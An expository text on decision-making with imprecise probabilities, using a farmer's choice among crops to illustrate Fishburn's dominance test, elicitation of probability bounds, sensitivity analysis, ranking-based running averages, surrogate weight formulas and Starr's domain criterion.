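Listing the corners is easy with three states, but the list grows quickly as states are added. Suppose someone knows only that none of ten states has a probability above 2/9. Each corner then has four states at 2/9 and a fifth at 1/9, and there are 1,260 such corners. Handing out the probability still takes one pass through the ten states.

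### Why the ranking has gaps

Under the farmer's bounds, the test gives only a partial ordering of the acts:

| Pair | Smallest lead of the first act | Largest lead | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B and A | 0.25 | 2.6 | B is better |
| B and S | 1.6 | 3.05 | B is better |
| C and S | 1.05 | 3.0 | C is better |
| B and C | −1.4 | 2.0 | Open |
| C and A | −1.25 | 3.8 | Open |
| A and S | −0.8 | 2.3 | Open |

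B dominates both A and S, which leaves B and C. Maximality, a rule covered in a later section, keeps exactly the acts that no single other act dominates, so it keeps these two.

An open pair is different from a tie. If B and C were equally good, adding 0.1 to B's utility in every state would make B better than C. With that addition, B's lead over C ranges from −1.3 to 2.1, so the pair is still open. The same table shows that the bounds leave B and C open, and C and A open, but rank B above A. If the open pairs were ties, A and B would each be as good as C and therefore as good as each other.

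The farmer can work out which tighter bounds would settle the choice between B and C. B's expected utility minus C's is 5 × p1 + p2 − 7 × p3. Since the probabilities add up to 1, this equals 1 + 4 × p1 − 8 × p3, so B is better when the chance of a wet season is below 1/8 plus half the chance of a dry one. If the farmer looks at the records again and lowers the upper bound for a wet season from 0.4 to 0.25, B is never worse than C. If the farmer instead raises the lower bound from 0.1 to 0.35, C is never worse than B.

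Other kinds of statement may not go far enough. If the farmer adds that a dry season is at least as likely as a wet one, B's smallest lead over C improves from −1.4 to −0.6, at (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and the pair stays open. Handing out the probability no longer works here, because the new statement links two states, but the corners and the linear programme still do. (When the farmer knows only the order of likelihood, there is a quicker method, which the next section describes.)

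The knowledge may also come from data that give only part of the information the decision needs. In an example from Pittarelli (2013), in *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities*, someone must guess the colour and shape of an object drawn from a container. They know that 70 per cent of the objects are black and the rest white, and that 60 per cent are spheres and the rest cylinders, but not the share of each combination of colour and shape. If the probability of a black sphere is x, the probabilities of a black cylinder, a white sphere and a white cylinder are 0.7 − x, 0.6 − x and x − 0.3. None of these can be negative, so x lies between 0.3 and 0.6.

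Pittarelli uses linear programming to find the range of expected utility for each guess. The range is −0.5 to 4 for a black sphere and −1 to 2.3 for a white cylinder. These ranges overlap, but the black sphere always has the higher expected utility, because its value is 15x − 5 and the white cylinder's is 11x − 4.3, and the difference, 4x − 0.7, is at least 0.5. The ranges are 0.1 to 3.4 for a black cylinder and −50 to 127 for a white sphere, and comparisons involving either of these guesses remain undecided.

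Many analysts would avoid the gaps by choosing one distribution to stand for the whole set. A popular choice is the maximum-entropy distribution, roughly the one that adds the least information to what the person already knows. In Pittarelli's example, this distribution treats colour and shape as independent and gives a black sphere a probability of 0.42 and a white one 0.18, which makes a white sphere the best guess. But the data are also consistent with there being no white spheres, in which case this guess is certain to lose 50. People usually defend maximum entropy with a theorem that most sequences of draws that fit the data have frequencies close to the maximum-entropy ones. Pittarelli objects that counting sequences does not show how probable each of them is.

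### Getting bounds from a person

The reliability of Fishburn's test depends on the bounds used in it. Fishburn ends the 1965 paper by noting how one might try to obtain them in practice. The simplest method is to ask people for them. Another is to observe betting, an approach that the statistician Cedric Smith developed in 1961. In the standard theory, a person has one fair price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 100 if the season is dry, and dividing that price by 100 gives their probability of a dry season. Smith allowed the buying and selling prices to differ. A farmer who would pay up to 20 for the ticket, but would not sell one for less than 45, has a lower probability of 0.2 and an upper probability of 0.45.

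However, a gap between the prices need not come from vague beliefs. Nau (1989), in *Decision Analysis with Indeterminate or Incoherent Probabilities*, observes that the other party's willingness to bet may be informative. If a grain merchant is eager to buy dry-season tickets, the merchant may have seen a forecast, so a careful farmer would leave a margin even with an exact probability in mind.

Another method is matching. An experimenter offers a prize if the season is dry, or the same prize for drawing a red ball from an urn with a known share of red balls, and varies the share until the person doesn't mind which bet they get. For someone with exact probabilities, the matching share is their probability. For someone with a range, it also depends on how cautious they are. Suppose a farmer's range for a dry season is 0.2 to 0.45, and the farmer values a bet by giving the lower chance of winning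 a weight of 0.7 and the higher 0.3. The matching share is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.45, or 0.275. The match for "not dry", whose range is 0.55 to 0.8, is 0.625. A neighbour who looks only at the lowest chance of winning, and whose range for a dry season is 0.275 to 0.375, would give the same two answers, so the experimenter could not tell the two farmers apart.

Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill (2026), in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, solve this by making the urn vague as well. Their urns hold known minimum shares of red and blue balls, and the person isn't told the colours of the rest. The experimenter looks for an urn that makes the person indifferent between betting on the event and betting on red, and also between betting against the event and betting on blue. For the farmer, that urn has at least 20 per cent red balls and at least 55 per cent blue, so the chance of red is between 0.2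 and 0.45. The neighbour's urn has at least 27.5 per cent red and at least 62.5 per cent blue. However cautious a person is, that caution affects the bet on the season and the bet on the urn alike, so it cancels out.

The method assumes that people are as cautious about seasons as they are about urns. It also fails if someone gives exactly equal weight to the lowest and highest chances, because their choices then depend only on the midpoint of the range, and many urns have the same midpoint. Abdellaoui and colleagues treat a weight above one half on the lowest chance as typical, which fits the caution that Ellsberg reported.

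They tried the method in three laboratory experiments with real incentives. In one, people bet on the colour of a chip from a bag after seeing a sample of earlier draws. The ranges moved in the direction of the sample, narrowed as the samples grew, and were usually consistent with the objective probabilities where these existed. The other two experiments used natural quantities, such as daily minimum winter temperatures in Paris, and the vast majority of people gave ranges with some width. In the bag experiment, the researchers also asked people to state their ranges directly. In aggregate, the stated ranges were similar to those inferred from the bets, but they tended to be wider when people had plenty of information.

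This is good news for the farmer's adviser, who can probably just ask. It matters more because there is no simple alternative. Weather forecasters can be scored so that they do best, on average, by reporting their true probability, but Seidenfeld and colleagues proved in 2012 that no continuous scoring rule of this kind exists for ranges.

An adviser also need not measure every probability equally well. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities in the Context of Decision-Making* (Sarin, 1976) shows how to identify a preferred act with imperfect knowledge of the probabilities and examines which questions best serve the decision. The farmer's bounds already rule out A, so a better figure for A's chances in a dry season would not help. It is more useful to ask whether the probability of a wet season is more than 1/8 plus half the probability of a dry one.

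Sage and White (1984) built ARIADNE, a computer program based on this kind of questioning, and described it in *Development of a Mixed Scanning Interactive System for Decision Support*. Users could enter the probability of an event as "between 0.3 and 0.45", or state that one event was no more than three times as likely as another. They could be equally imprecise about how much they valued each outcome. The program used linear programming to find which options dominated others and drew the result as a diagram. The user could then choose, or add more detail and look again. Sage and White did not want to press users for more precision than the users thought appropriate. They reported that, of the methods they tried, only linear programming found all the dominance relations quickly enough for someone waiting at the screen.

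ARIADNE could also work backwards. A user ranked some options by overall impression, and the program calculated what the ranking implied about the weights they gave to different goals. The same method works for probabilities. If the farmer has always been happy to turn down a bet that wins 3 in a wet season and loses 1 otherwise, then 3 × p3 − (p1 + p2) is at most zero, so the chance of a wet season is at most 1/4. By the earlier calculation, this is just enough to make B never worse than C.

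### How large an error changes the choice

Many people would rather give a best estimate of the probabilities and ask how far it can be trusted. Herbert Isaacs's *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors* (1963) derives a formula for how sensitive a decision is to errors in the probabilities and suggests a way to choose when the decision is very sensitive. In *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors: A Reexamination* (1968), Fishburn, Murphy and Isaacs outline six ways to help someone who is not satisfied with their own probabilities, and develop one in detail. It measures how much the person's initial estimate would have to change before a different act became the best, and they give an algorithm that finds the smallest such change step by step.

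Suppose the farmer's best estimate is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. B is then barely ahead of A, by 6.7 to 6.6. The probability triangle can be divided into regions according to which act is best, and the shortest line from the estimate to A's region gives the smallest change that makes A as good as B. By ordinary straight-line distance between the lists of probabilities, the nearest point in A's region is about (0.512, 0.292, 0.196). The nearest point in C's region is (0.4, 0.275, 0.325), where B and C are both worth 6.1. So an error of little more than one percentage point in the chance of a dry season could make A the better choice, while making C best would take an error of more than twelve points in the chance of a wet season. S has no region, so no error could make it best.

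In the 1965 paper, Fishburn starts with a set of distributions and tries to rank the acts, whereas this calculation starts with one distribution and finds how large a set around it would leave the choice unchanged. B is the best act for every distribution within about 0.015 of the farmer's estimate, so B dominates the others if the farmer is confident that the error is smaller than that.

The result depends on how we measure distance. The straight-line measure treats errors in all the probabilities as equally likely, but the farmer may have good records of dry seasons and poor records of wet ones. According to Nau, the 1968 paper allows for this by weighting the distances. If the farmer were certain that an average season has a probability of 0.3, for example, only the split between dry and wet could be wrong. A would overtake B if 0.014 of probability moved from wet to dry, and C would overtake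 B if 0.117 moved from dry to wet.

The distance to the nearest region also doesn't measure how much is at stake. Just beyond the border, A is better than B, but by so little that the farmer should hardly care. *Sensitivity of Bayes Procedures to the Prior Distribution* (1969) modifies the method to find the nearest distribution at which changing the decision would bring an expected gain of some fixed amount. If the farmer would ignore any gain below 0.5, the nearest distribution that matters is about (0.572, 0.251, 0.178), which is six times as far from the estimate as the border. A small error in the estimate could therefore make another act slightly better than B, but the error would have to be much larger for the farmer to regret choosing B.

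### Are bounds easier to state than numbers?

If the farmer can't say whether the chance of a dry season is 0.3 or 0.35, it seems odd to expect a firm answer on whether the upper bound is 0.45 or 0.46. Nau describes the problem in terms of confidence. Someone who puts a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 would presumably be more confident that it lies between 0.55 and 0.85, and might say, with less confidence, that it lies between 0.65 and 0.75. Nothing marks one of these ranges as the person's real one, so the bounds are unreliable too.

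A bound needs to be only as accurate as the decision requires. Suppose the farmer's upper bound for a dry season is u instead of 0.45. For u between 0.4 and 0.6, B's smallest lead over A is 3.4 − 7 × u. This is 0.25 at 0.45 and 0.18 at 0.46, and it stays positive until u reaches about 0.486. The farmer can therefore reject A without deciding between 0.45 and 0.46. A farmer who thought the bound might be as high as 0.5 would have to refine that estimate or keep A on the list.

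This reply does not help when the result is close. One could then describe how plausible each value in the range is by giving it a probability. Freeling objects that these new probabilities are as hard to state as the old ones, so they would need probabilities of their own, and so on without end. Freeling also objects that averaging over them removes the imprecision they were meant to describe. If the farmer thinks every value between 0.2 and 0.45 is equally plausible for a dry season, the average is a single number, 0.325. Freeling preferred a series of ranges, one inside the other, for different degrees of confidence. But these take more effort to obtain, and Freeling thought a single range reasonable for a first look at a problem because experience had shown that it was often enough.

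Nau developed the idea of nested ranges and defined the degrees of confidence in terms of bets. A lower probability of 0.6 with a confidence of 0.8 means the person would bet on the event at those odds but would risk no more than 80 per cent of their total stake. At a lower probability of 0.65 they might risk only half. For each act, Nau's method calculates how much the person would have to weaken their statements before that act could be the best.

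Nau tried this on an example adapted from the 1968 paper, with six acts and three states. For each of three probabilities, the person gave a wide range with full confidence and a narrower one with half confidence. Two acts could be best without any retreat, three others could be best only with differing amounts of retreat, and one was never best. To separate the leading two, the person added a single best guess for each probability, with a confidence of only 0.1. The guesses were slightly inconsistent, because the first two implied 0.625 for the third and the person had said 0.65. The method found a compromise that put one of the two leading acts ahead.

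The compromise is useful because people's probability judgements often contradict each other, and Fishburn's test cannot be used if the credal set is empty. But the confidence weights may not avoid the regress that Freeling described, since a person could be as unsure of a weight of 0.8 as of a probability. Nau replies that each step has described a new kind of behaviour. A single probability corresponds to a single betting price, a range to separate prices for buying and selling, and a set of weights to limits on how much the person will stake. It is hard to say what behaviour a further layer would describe. This explains why the process can stop, but the weights are still no easier to state. Nau also quotes Freeling, who admitted after months of work on such schemes to being unable to write down a function that described their own probability.

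The other complaint about ranges is that they may leave the choice open. Freeling suggests three ways to go on when no act dominates the rest. The person can keep answering questions until one does, or choose by their best estimates and use the ranges as a warning. They can also choose an act whose lowest and highest expected utilities are both at least as high as those of every other act, if there is one. For the farmer, this rule selects B, whose range is 5.6 to 7.05, over C, whose range is 5.05 to 7. However, the rule compares ends of ranges that come from different distributions, the same mistake that made A look like a rival to B. If the true probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, B's expected utility is 1.4 lower than C's.

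That 1.4 is also the most that thinking more about the probabilities could be worth to someone about to plant B. Freeling proposed a calculation of this kind, called the value of coherence, to help people decide whether to continue an analysis. With plain ranges the value is also a range, here from 0 to 1.4. If another week of questions costs the farmer more than 1.4, perhaps because the planting season is ending, it's better to stop.

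Nau defends leaving the choice open. If a person's beliefs are partly indeterminate, their preferences between acts may be too, and any formula that forces a single answer will be arbitrary. Nau adds that when small changes in the inputs change the recommended act, it is already good practice to report that the best act is uncertain. The person might then refine their judgements or consider something missing from the table, such as how much work each crop needs.

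Nau also classes Fishburn's early work among "mainly computational devices". It calculates what follows from imprecise probabilities without explaining why they are imprecise. That is a fair description, and the test has lasted partly because it doesn't depend on such an explanation. People can use it whether or not they think the farmer has exact probabilities hidden in his mind, and they will disagree only about what to do with B and C.

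## When only the order of likelihood is known

People often find it easier to rank events by likelihood than to say how likely each is. A farmer who cannot give even rough bounds on the probabilities may still be sure that dry seasons are the most common and wet ones the rarest. This gives p1 ≥ p2 ≥ p3, where p1 is the probability of a dry season and p3 that of a wet one. Pearman (1977), in *Uncertainty and the transport investment decision*, argues that it is unreasonable to ask planners for exact probabilities but plausible that they can rank them, and that ignoring a ranking can only lead to poorer decisions.

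A ranking is a set of inequalities, so the approach in Fishburn's 1965 paper covers it, and a linear programme could test each pair of acts. But a full ranking is simple enough that the farmer can test them by adding and dividing.

### Running averages

The distributions that fit the ranking form a small triangle inside the probability triangle. Its corners are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), because every such distribution is a weighted average of these three. For example, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is 0.6 of the third corner, 0.2 of the second and 0.2 of the first. The third corner contributes 0.2 to every state, the second adds 0.1 each to states 1 and 2, and the first adds 0.2 to state 1.

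At each corner, an act's expected utility is the plain average of its utilities in the likeliest state, the two likeliest states or all three:

| Act | State 1 | Average of states 1 and 2 | Average of all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 | 7 | 4.67 |
| B | 8 | 7.5 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 4.5 | 6.33 |
| S | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The largest and smallest of these running averages are the act's highest and lowest expected utilities. A's expected utility ranges from 4.67 to 12, and B's from 6 to 8.

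Pearman proves this for any number of states by replacing the probabilities with new unknowns. With three states, these are the gaps between neighbours in the ranking, p1 − p2 and p2 − p3, and p3 itself. None can be negative, and the first plus twice the second plus three times the third must equal 1. A linear programme with one such condition has an optimal solution in which only one unknown is nonzero. The best and worst cases therefore each divide the probability evenly among the first few states.

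The distributions consistent with a ranking of ten states form a set with only ten corners, compared with 1,260 for the bounds in the previous section. This set is one part in 3.6 million of all possible distributions. But the most likely state can still have any probability from 0.1 to 1, which is why the running averages of an act like A can be so far apart.

### Comparing two acts

To compare B with S, take B's lead in each state, which is 4, 3 and −1, and add the leads up in order of likelihood. The partial sums are 4, 7 and 6. If d1, d2 and d3 stand for the leads, B's lead in expected utility is

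(p1 − p2) × d1 + (p2 − p3) × (d1 + d2) + p3 × (d1 + d2 + d3).

The ranking ensures that none of the multipliers is negative, and they cannot all be zero. So if every partial sum is positive, B is better under every distribution that fits the ranking. If one of the sums is negative, B is worse when the probability is divided evenly among the states up to that point. The partial sums therefore settle exactly which pairs the ranking can decide:

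| Pair | Leads of the first act | Partial sums | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and S | 8, −2, −4 | 8, 6, 2 | A is better |
| B and S | 4, 3, −1 | 4, 7, 6 | B is better |
| A and B | 4, −5, −3 | 4, −1, −4 | Open |
| A and C | 9, −4, −10 | 9, 5, −5 | Open |
| B and C | 5, 1, −7 | 5, 6, −1 | Open |
| C and S | −1, 2, 6 | −1, 1, 7 | Open |

The farmer can rule out S, renting out the field, although no crop dominates it state by state. Crop A's advantage of 8 over S in the most likely season outweighs its disadvantages of 2 and 4 in the other two.

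The farmer does not need the whole ranking for this. If the farmer knows only that a dry season is at least as likely as each of the others, the corners are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and A and B both have a higher expected utility than S at all four. With a partial ranking of this kind, every corner divides the probability evenly over a group of states, and a group that contains a state also contains every state known to be at least as likely.

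B nearly eliminates C too, because C is better only if the three seasons are almost equally likely. For example, if average and wet seasons have the same probability, C is better only when the probability of a dry season is below 0.375.

### Stochastic dominance

The same partial sums appear when the decision maker knows the probabilities and can only rank the outcomes. Suppose that one seed treatment gives a good harvest with probability 0.4, a fair one with 0.3 and a poor one with 0.3. For a second treatment the probabilities are 0.3, 0.35 and 0.35. The farmer prefers good to fair and fair to poor but has no utilities for them. The differences in probability are 0.1, −0.05 and −0.05, and their partial sums are 0.1, 0.05 and 0. The first treatment's lead in expected utility is

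0.1 × (good − fair) + 0.05 × (fair − poor),

which is positive whatever the utilities are. Economists call this relation first-order stochastic dominance. The first treatment is at least as likely as the second to produce a fair harvest or better, and more likely to produce a good one. In the ranking problem the utilities are the known numbers and the probabilities are in order. Here the two have changed places, and the algebra is the same.

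Fishburn worked on both problems. Fishburn (1989) says that stochastic dominance entered decision theory in the early 1950s, and lists his 1964 book *Decision and Value Theory* among the works that introduced it, before a cluster of important papers around 1969 to 1971. The book sets up decisions as stochastic dominance requires. *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (Fishburn 1970) explains that the 1964 book attaches probabilities to the consequences of each act, whereas Savage's theory attaches them to states. Fishburn's 1965 paper also uses states.

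Fishburn regards the two formulations as equivalent under a suitable interpretation, but a ranking can be enough to choose an act under one and not the other. If the farmer ranks the states, both acts share one distribution, as in the comparisons so far. If the farmer ranks the consequences of each act separately, the probabilities for one act may not limit those for another. One act can then have its highest expected utility while another has its lowest, so overlapping ranges do leave the choice open.

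### A new table about which nothing is known

Menges and Kofler (1980), in *Prognosen bei partieller Information*, a paper on economic forecasting, describe any set of distributions with straight-line boundaries by its corners. Multiplying the table of utilities by the list of corners produces a new table with one column for each corner. Every choice of weights on these columns corresponds to a distribution in the set, and every distribution in the set corresponds to some choice of weights. The farmer's table of running averages is a table of this kind. It already takes the ranking into account, so the farmer now has a decision with three columns and no information about their weights.

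All four classical rules can be applied to this new table:

| Rule | A | B | C | S | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximin (lowest average) | 4.67 | 6 | 3 | 4 | B |
| Hurwicz (halfway between lowest and highest average) | 8.33 | 7 | 4.67 | 4 | A |
| Minimax regret (largest regret, where less is better) | 1.67 | 4 | 9 | 8 | A |
| Equal weights (average of the averages) | 7.89 | 7.17 | 4.61 | 4 | A |

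On the original table, these rules selected S, C, B and C respectively. With the likelihood ranking, they disagree only about A and B. Menges and Kofler recommend the first rule, which amounts to choosing the act with the highest minimum expected utility.

However, the new columns are not interchangeable in the way the seasons were to a farmer who knew nothing about the weather. The first column stands for a dry season being certain, and the last for all three seasons being equally likely. Most farmers would find the first far-fetched, so a rule that treats the columns alike, as the equal-weights rule does, needs further defence.

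Menges and Kofler also consider information about information. They imagine two institutes that rank the chances of the dollar falling, holding steady or rising. The institutes disagree about part of the order, and a policymaker trusts one more than the other. Suppose one forecaster gives the farmer the order dry, average, wet, and another gives dry, wet, average. If the farmer thinks the first is at least as likely to be right, the possible distributions are blends of the two rankings in which the first gets at least half the weight. The blended set has extra corners, such as (5/12, 1/6, 5/12). A and B still beat S at every corner, but C's greatest possible lead over B doubles, from 0.33 to 0.67. Menges and Kofler state that layers of information like these can always be reduced to a single set without changing the cautious choice, provided the layers are independent.

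### Kmietowicz and Pearman

The method of running averages came into management science through a group of British economists. C. M. Cannon and Z. W. Kmietowicz published a paper on it in 1974, and Kmietowicz and Alan Pearman, who was at the University of Leeds, extended it over the following years. Pearman's 1977 paper applies it to roads and public transport, where planners have to commit money for decades and rarely have good probabilities. An invented example has three schemes and six possible futures, in order of likelihood. The figures are net benefits in millions of pounds:

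| Scheme | Benefit in futures 1 to 6 | Running averages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6, 8, 13, 17, 26, 8 | 6, 7, 9, 11, 14, 13 |
| 2 | 16, 10, 10, 12, 20, 22 | 16, 13, 12, 12, 13.6, 15 |
| 3 | 9, 11, 10, 18, 16, 24 | 9, 10, 10, 12, 12.8, 14.7 |

Without the ranking, maximax selects scheme 1, maximin and minimax regret select scheme 2, and Hurwicz's rule with equal weights narrowly selects scheme 3. With the ranking, scheme 2 has both the highest minimum and the highest maximum expected benefit. Pearman admits that it would be fairly rare for one scheme to lead on both.

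It also goes further than the ranking justifies. The partial sums show that scheme 2 is never worse than scheme 3, so the planner can drop scheme 3. But if the first five futures are equally likely and the sixth is impossible, scheme 1 averages 14 and scheme 2 only 13.6. A planner who looked only at the highest and lowest averages would not notice that scheme 1 has not been ruled out.

In 1976 Kmietowicz and Pearman also proposed a measure of how widely an act's results might vary around their average. They calculated the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, at each corner and took the largest as the maximum variance. This method can fail because variance, unlike expected utility, does not always reach its maximum at a corner. The farmer's act A has variances of 0, 25 and 27.6 at the three corners, but a variance of 30.75 at (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which also fits the ranking. The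 largest corner value is therefore only a lower limit on the maximum. In the transport example the error is small, and scheme 2 still has the lowest maximum variance.

In 1981 Kmietowicz and Pearman collected their results in a short book, *Decision Theory and Incomplete Knowledge*. Ryan (1983), reviewing it in *Metrika*, called it "a worthless book". Ryan was not a neutral reviewer. By Ryan's account, Kmietowicz gave a seminar at Hull in November 1976, and Ryan immediately pointed out that the same results, and more general ones, follow from treating the decision as a game in which nature chooses the probabilities subject to constraints. Ryan reported sending a paper saying so the next month and receiving no answer. Ryan described the book as the group's earlier work plus an incorrect version of part of that paper.

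One of Ryan's criticisms is that the book assumes the decision maker will pick a single act, although a mixed act generally does better in a game against nature. This is right, but it matters less once the ranking is known. With no knowledge of the probabilities, the best mixture guaranteed the farmer 6.025, while S, the single act with the highest guarantee, guaranteed 4. With the ranking, B alone guarantees 6, and the best mixture, which chooses B with probability 5/8 and C with probability 3/8, guarantees 6.125.

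Ryan also criticised the use of variance. Judging acts by their mean and variance makes sense if utility is a quadratic function of money, but such a function reaches a peak, after which more money makes a person worse off. This is a serious objection to the variance calculations, though not to the running averages. Ryan also thought the main theorem unsurprising and its proof in the book far too long. The derivation in Pearman's 1977 paper takes less than a page, so the theorem is indeed elementary, but that is no defect in a method meant for planners without a computer to hand.

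### Saying how much likelier

A farmer who ranks the seasons by likelihood will often know a little more, such as that a dry season is clearly more likely than an average one. Replacing p1 ≥ p2 with p1 > p2 makes almost no difference, because the two probabilities can still be arbitrarily close, but requiring a minimum gap does. Suppose each season's probability is at least 0.1 higher than the next, so that p1 ≥ p2 + 0.1 and p2 ≥ p3 + 0.1.

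The gaps themselves use up some of the probability. State 1 must have at least 0.2 and state 2 at least 0.1, which leaves 0.7 to distribute in a way that respects the plain ranking. An act's expected utility at each new corner is therefore 0.2 × u1 + 0.1 × u2, plus 0.7 times the matching running average:

| Act | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0.55, 0.45, 0) | (0.43, 0.33, 0.23) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 11 | 7.5 | 5.87 |
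| B | 7.9 | 7.55 | 6.5 |
| C | 3.3 | 4.35 | 5.63 |
| S | 4 | 4 | 4 |

C's highest expected utility is now 5.63, which is below the lowest for both A (5.87) and B (6.5), so the farmer can drop C.

Much smaller gaps would be enough for B to beat C throughout. If the minimum gap is g, B's smallest lead over C is 12 × g − 1/3, which is positive once g exceeds 1/36, or just under three percentage points. Settling the choice between A and B requires much larger gaps. A beats B throughout only if each gap is at least 0.19, and B can never beat A throughout, because A is better whenever a dry season is close to certain.

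### The centre of the ranked region

Someone who must choose between A and B and knows only the ranking might use the distribution in the middle of the ranked region. This is the average of the three corners, (11/18, 5/18, 2/18), or about 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. With n states, the ith most likely gets probability (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + ... + 1/n)/n. F. Hutton Barron proposed this formula in 1992 to weight criteria such as cost and safety when a person can only rank their importance.

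Criteria and states work alike here, because in both cases an option's score is a weighted sum. *Ranking with Partial Information*, from 1985, compares options two at a time using partial information about such weights and applies the method to materials for containing nuclear waste. People in that field know the centre of the region as rank-order centroid weights. Danielson, Ekenberg and Paulsson (2018), in *Utilizing Surrogate Numbers for Probability Elicitation*, bring the centroid formula and several rivals back to probabilities. On the farmer's table, the formulas do not agree:

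| Formula | How it sets the probabilities | Probabilities | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centroid | Average of the corners | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 7.89 | 7.17 |
| Rank reciprocal | In proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 0.55, 0.27, 0.18 | 7.09 | 6.82 |
| Sum reciprocal | A blend of the other two rank formulas | 0.52, 0.30, 0.17 | 6.87 | 6.83 |
| Rank sum | In proportion to 3, 2, 1 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 | 6.67 | 6.83 |

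The centroid's lead of 0.72 for A comes from the high probability it gives a dry season. The centroid is also the equal-weights rule from the table of averages, and it has a similar weakness. Suppose the farmer again divides the dry season according to whether the spring is calm or windy. An average season might be likelier than either kind of dry season, though less likely than the two together. If the order from most to least likely is average, dry and calm, dry and windy, wet, the formula gives an average season 0.52 and the two dry ones 0.42 in total. This reverses the farmer's original belief that a dry season was likelier than an average one.

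Researchers have mostly tested the formulas by simulation. A computer draws a set of "true" probabilities or weights, keeps only their order, and fills a table with random payoffs. It then checks whether the formula selects the option that is best under the true numbers. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* (1996) found that three formulas did surprisingly well and that the centroid was the most accurate of the three.

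Danielson and colleagues explain why this was to be expected. If the computer draws the true probabilities so that all distributions are equally likely, the centroid does best. If it draws a separate random number for each state and then rescales them to add up to 1, the probabilities are more evenly spaced and the rank-sum formula does best. The first result is nearly guaranteed, because an act's expected utility at the centroid equals its average expected utility over the whole region. When the truth is equally likely to lie anywhere in the region, no other choice based on the ranking alone can do better on average.

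Lakmayer and Danielson (2025), in *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems*, measured how much the method of drawing matters. With nine criteria and nine options, the centroid matched the true choice 83.7 per cent of the time under the first method and 76.2 per cent under the second. The rank-sum formula's rate rose from 76.0 to 87.3 per cent. The sum-reciprocal formula stayed between 81 and 83 per cent, so they consider it the most robust.

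Their study also reports that linear programming, used to pick the option with the highest possible score under the ranking, was right 33.9 per cent of the time with three options and 11.4 per cent with nine, about the same as picking at random. An option that scores well on the most important criterion is more likely than others to be the best overall, so any sensible use of the highest score should beat chance. The poor result seems more likely to come from a programming error than from the method itself.

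*An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compared eight formulas with a large sample of weights that people had actually given, which is a better test than simulated judgements. The sum-reciprocal formula came closest on average, and the centroid did relatively poorly. A formula that makes each weight 0.716 times the one before did as well as sum reciprocal on three of the four measures. For the farmer, sum reciprocal favours A by 0.04, while the constant ratio gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 and favours B by 0.5. The study's weights were for criteria, and people's probabilities for events may follow a different pattern.

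It may be better to ask for a little more than a ranking. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* simulated people judging, with random errors, how many times more important one criterion is than another. Despite the errors, these ratios could lead to better choices than a ranking alone. Danielson and colleagues let people say that one event is "slightly more probable", "more probable" or "much more probable" than the next. In their simulations with three consequences and three options, this raised the share of correct choices from about 87 per cent to as much as 91 per cent.

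They also describe a software team deciding whether to rewrite a system in C or look for a better version of Prolog, the language it already used. For the Prolog option, the most likely outcome was that only fragments of a prototype would be ready on time. When the outcomes were only ranked, the sum-reciprocal formula gave that outcome a probability of 0.52 and favoured Prolog. Once the team said that it was much more probable than the others, its probability rose to 0.66 and the formula favoured the rewrite. Weakening "much more probable" by one step, and slightly separating the other two outcomes in probability, would have made the formula favour Prolog again.

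One well-chosen question helps the farmer more than any of these formulas. A is better than B exactly when the probability of a dry season exceeds 3/7 plus 2/7 of the probability of an average one. If average seasons come about three years in ten, the farmer only has to say whether dry ones come more than 51 per cent of the time.

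## Starr's domain criterion

When several crops remain after Fishburn's test, the rule that later writers credit to Starr selects one. An act's domain is the part of the credal set in which that act has the highest expected utility, and the rule selects the act with the largest domain.

### Finding the domains

If the farmer knows nothing about the seasons, the domains cover the whole probability triangle. A is best near corner 1, B near corner 2 and C near corner 3. The borders between the domains are the straight lines along which two crops have the same expected utility:

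- A and B tie where 4 × p1 = 5 × p2 + 3 × p3.
- A and C tie where 9 × p1 = 4 × p2 + 10 × p3.
- B and C tie where 5 × p1 + p2 = 7 × p3.

The three lines meet at (0.475, 0.1625, 0.3625), where each crop is worth 6.025. Everywhere else at least one crop is worth more than that, so S, which is always worth 4, has no domain.

To find the area of A's domain, which has four corners, cut it in two along the line from (1, 0, 0) to the meeting point. A triangle with one corner at (1, 0, 0) and the others at (x1, x2, x3) and (y1, y2, y3) covers a fraction x2 × y3 − x3 × y2 of the whole probability triangle, ignoring any minus sign. The two pieces are therefore 4/9 × 0.3625, or 0.161, and 0.1625 × 9/19, or 0.077. Together they make 0.238. The other crops work the same way from their own corners:

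| Act | Corners of its domain | Share of the triangle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0, 0), (5/9, 4/9, 0), the meeting point, (10/19, 0, 9/19) | 23.8% |
| B | (0, 1, 0), (5/9, 4/9, 0), the meeting point, (0, 7/8, 1/8) | 26.1% |
| C | (0, 0, 1), (0, 7/8, 1/8), the meeting point, (10/19, 0, 9/19) | 50.1% |
| S | None | 0% |

Starr's rule therefore selects C. If the farmer knows something about the probabilities, the same borders apply, but only the area inside the credal set counts:

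| What the farmer knows | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 23.8% | 26.1% | 50.1% |
| Dry at least as likely as average, and wet at most 0.5 | 63.5% | 17.9% | 18.6% |
| Dry 0.2 to 0.45, average 0.2 to 0.5, wet 0.1 to 0.4 | 0% | 53.5% | 46.5% |
| Dry at least as likely as average, and average as wet | 66.7% | 32.7% | 0.6% |

Each crop wins in at least one row. More knowledge can never reverse a ranking from Fishburn's method, but it can reverse a choice made by Starr's rule. A farmer who plans to plant C and then learns only the order of likelihood will switch to A, and C will have almost no domain left. That is reasonable for a rule that must always produce a choice, but it means a choice made on little knowledge is provisional.

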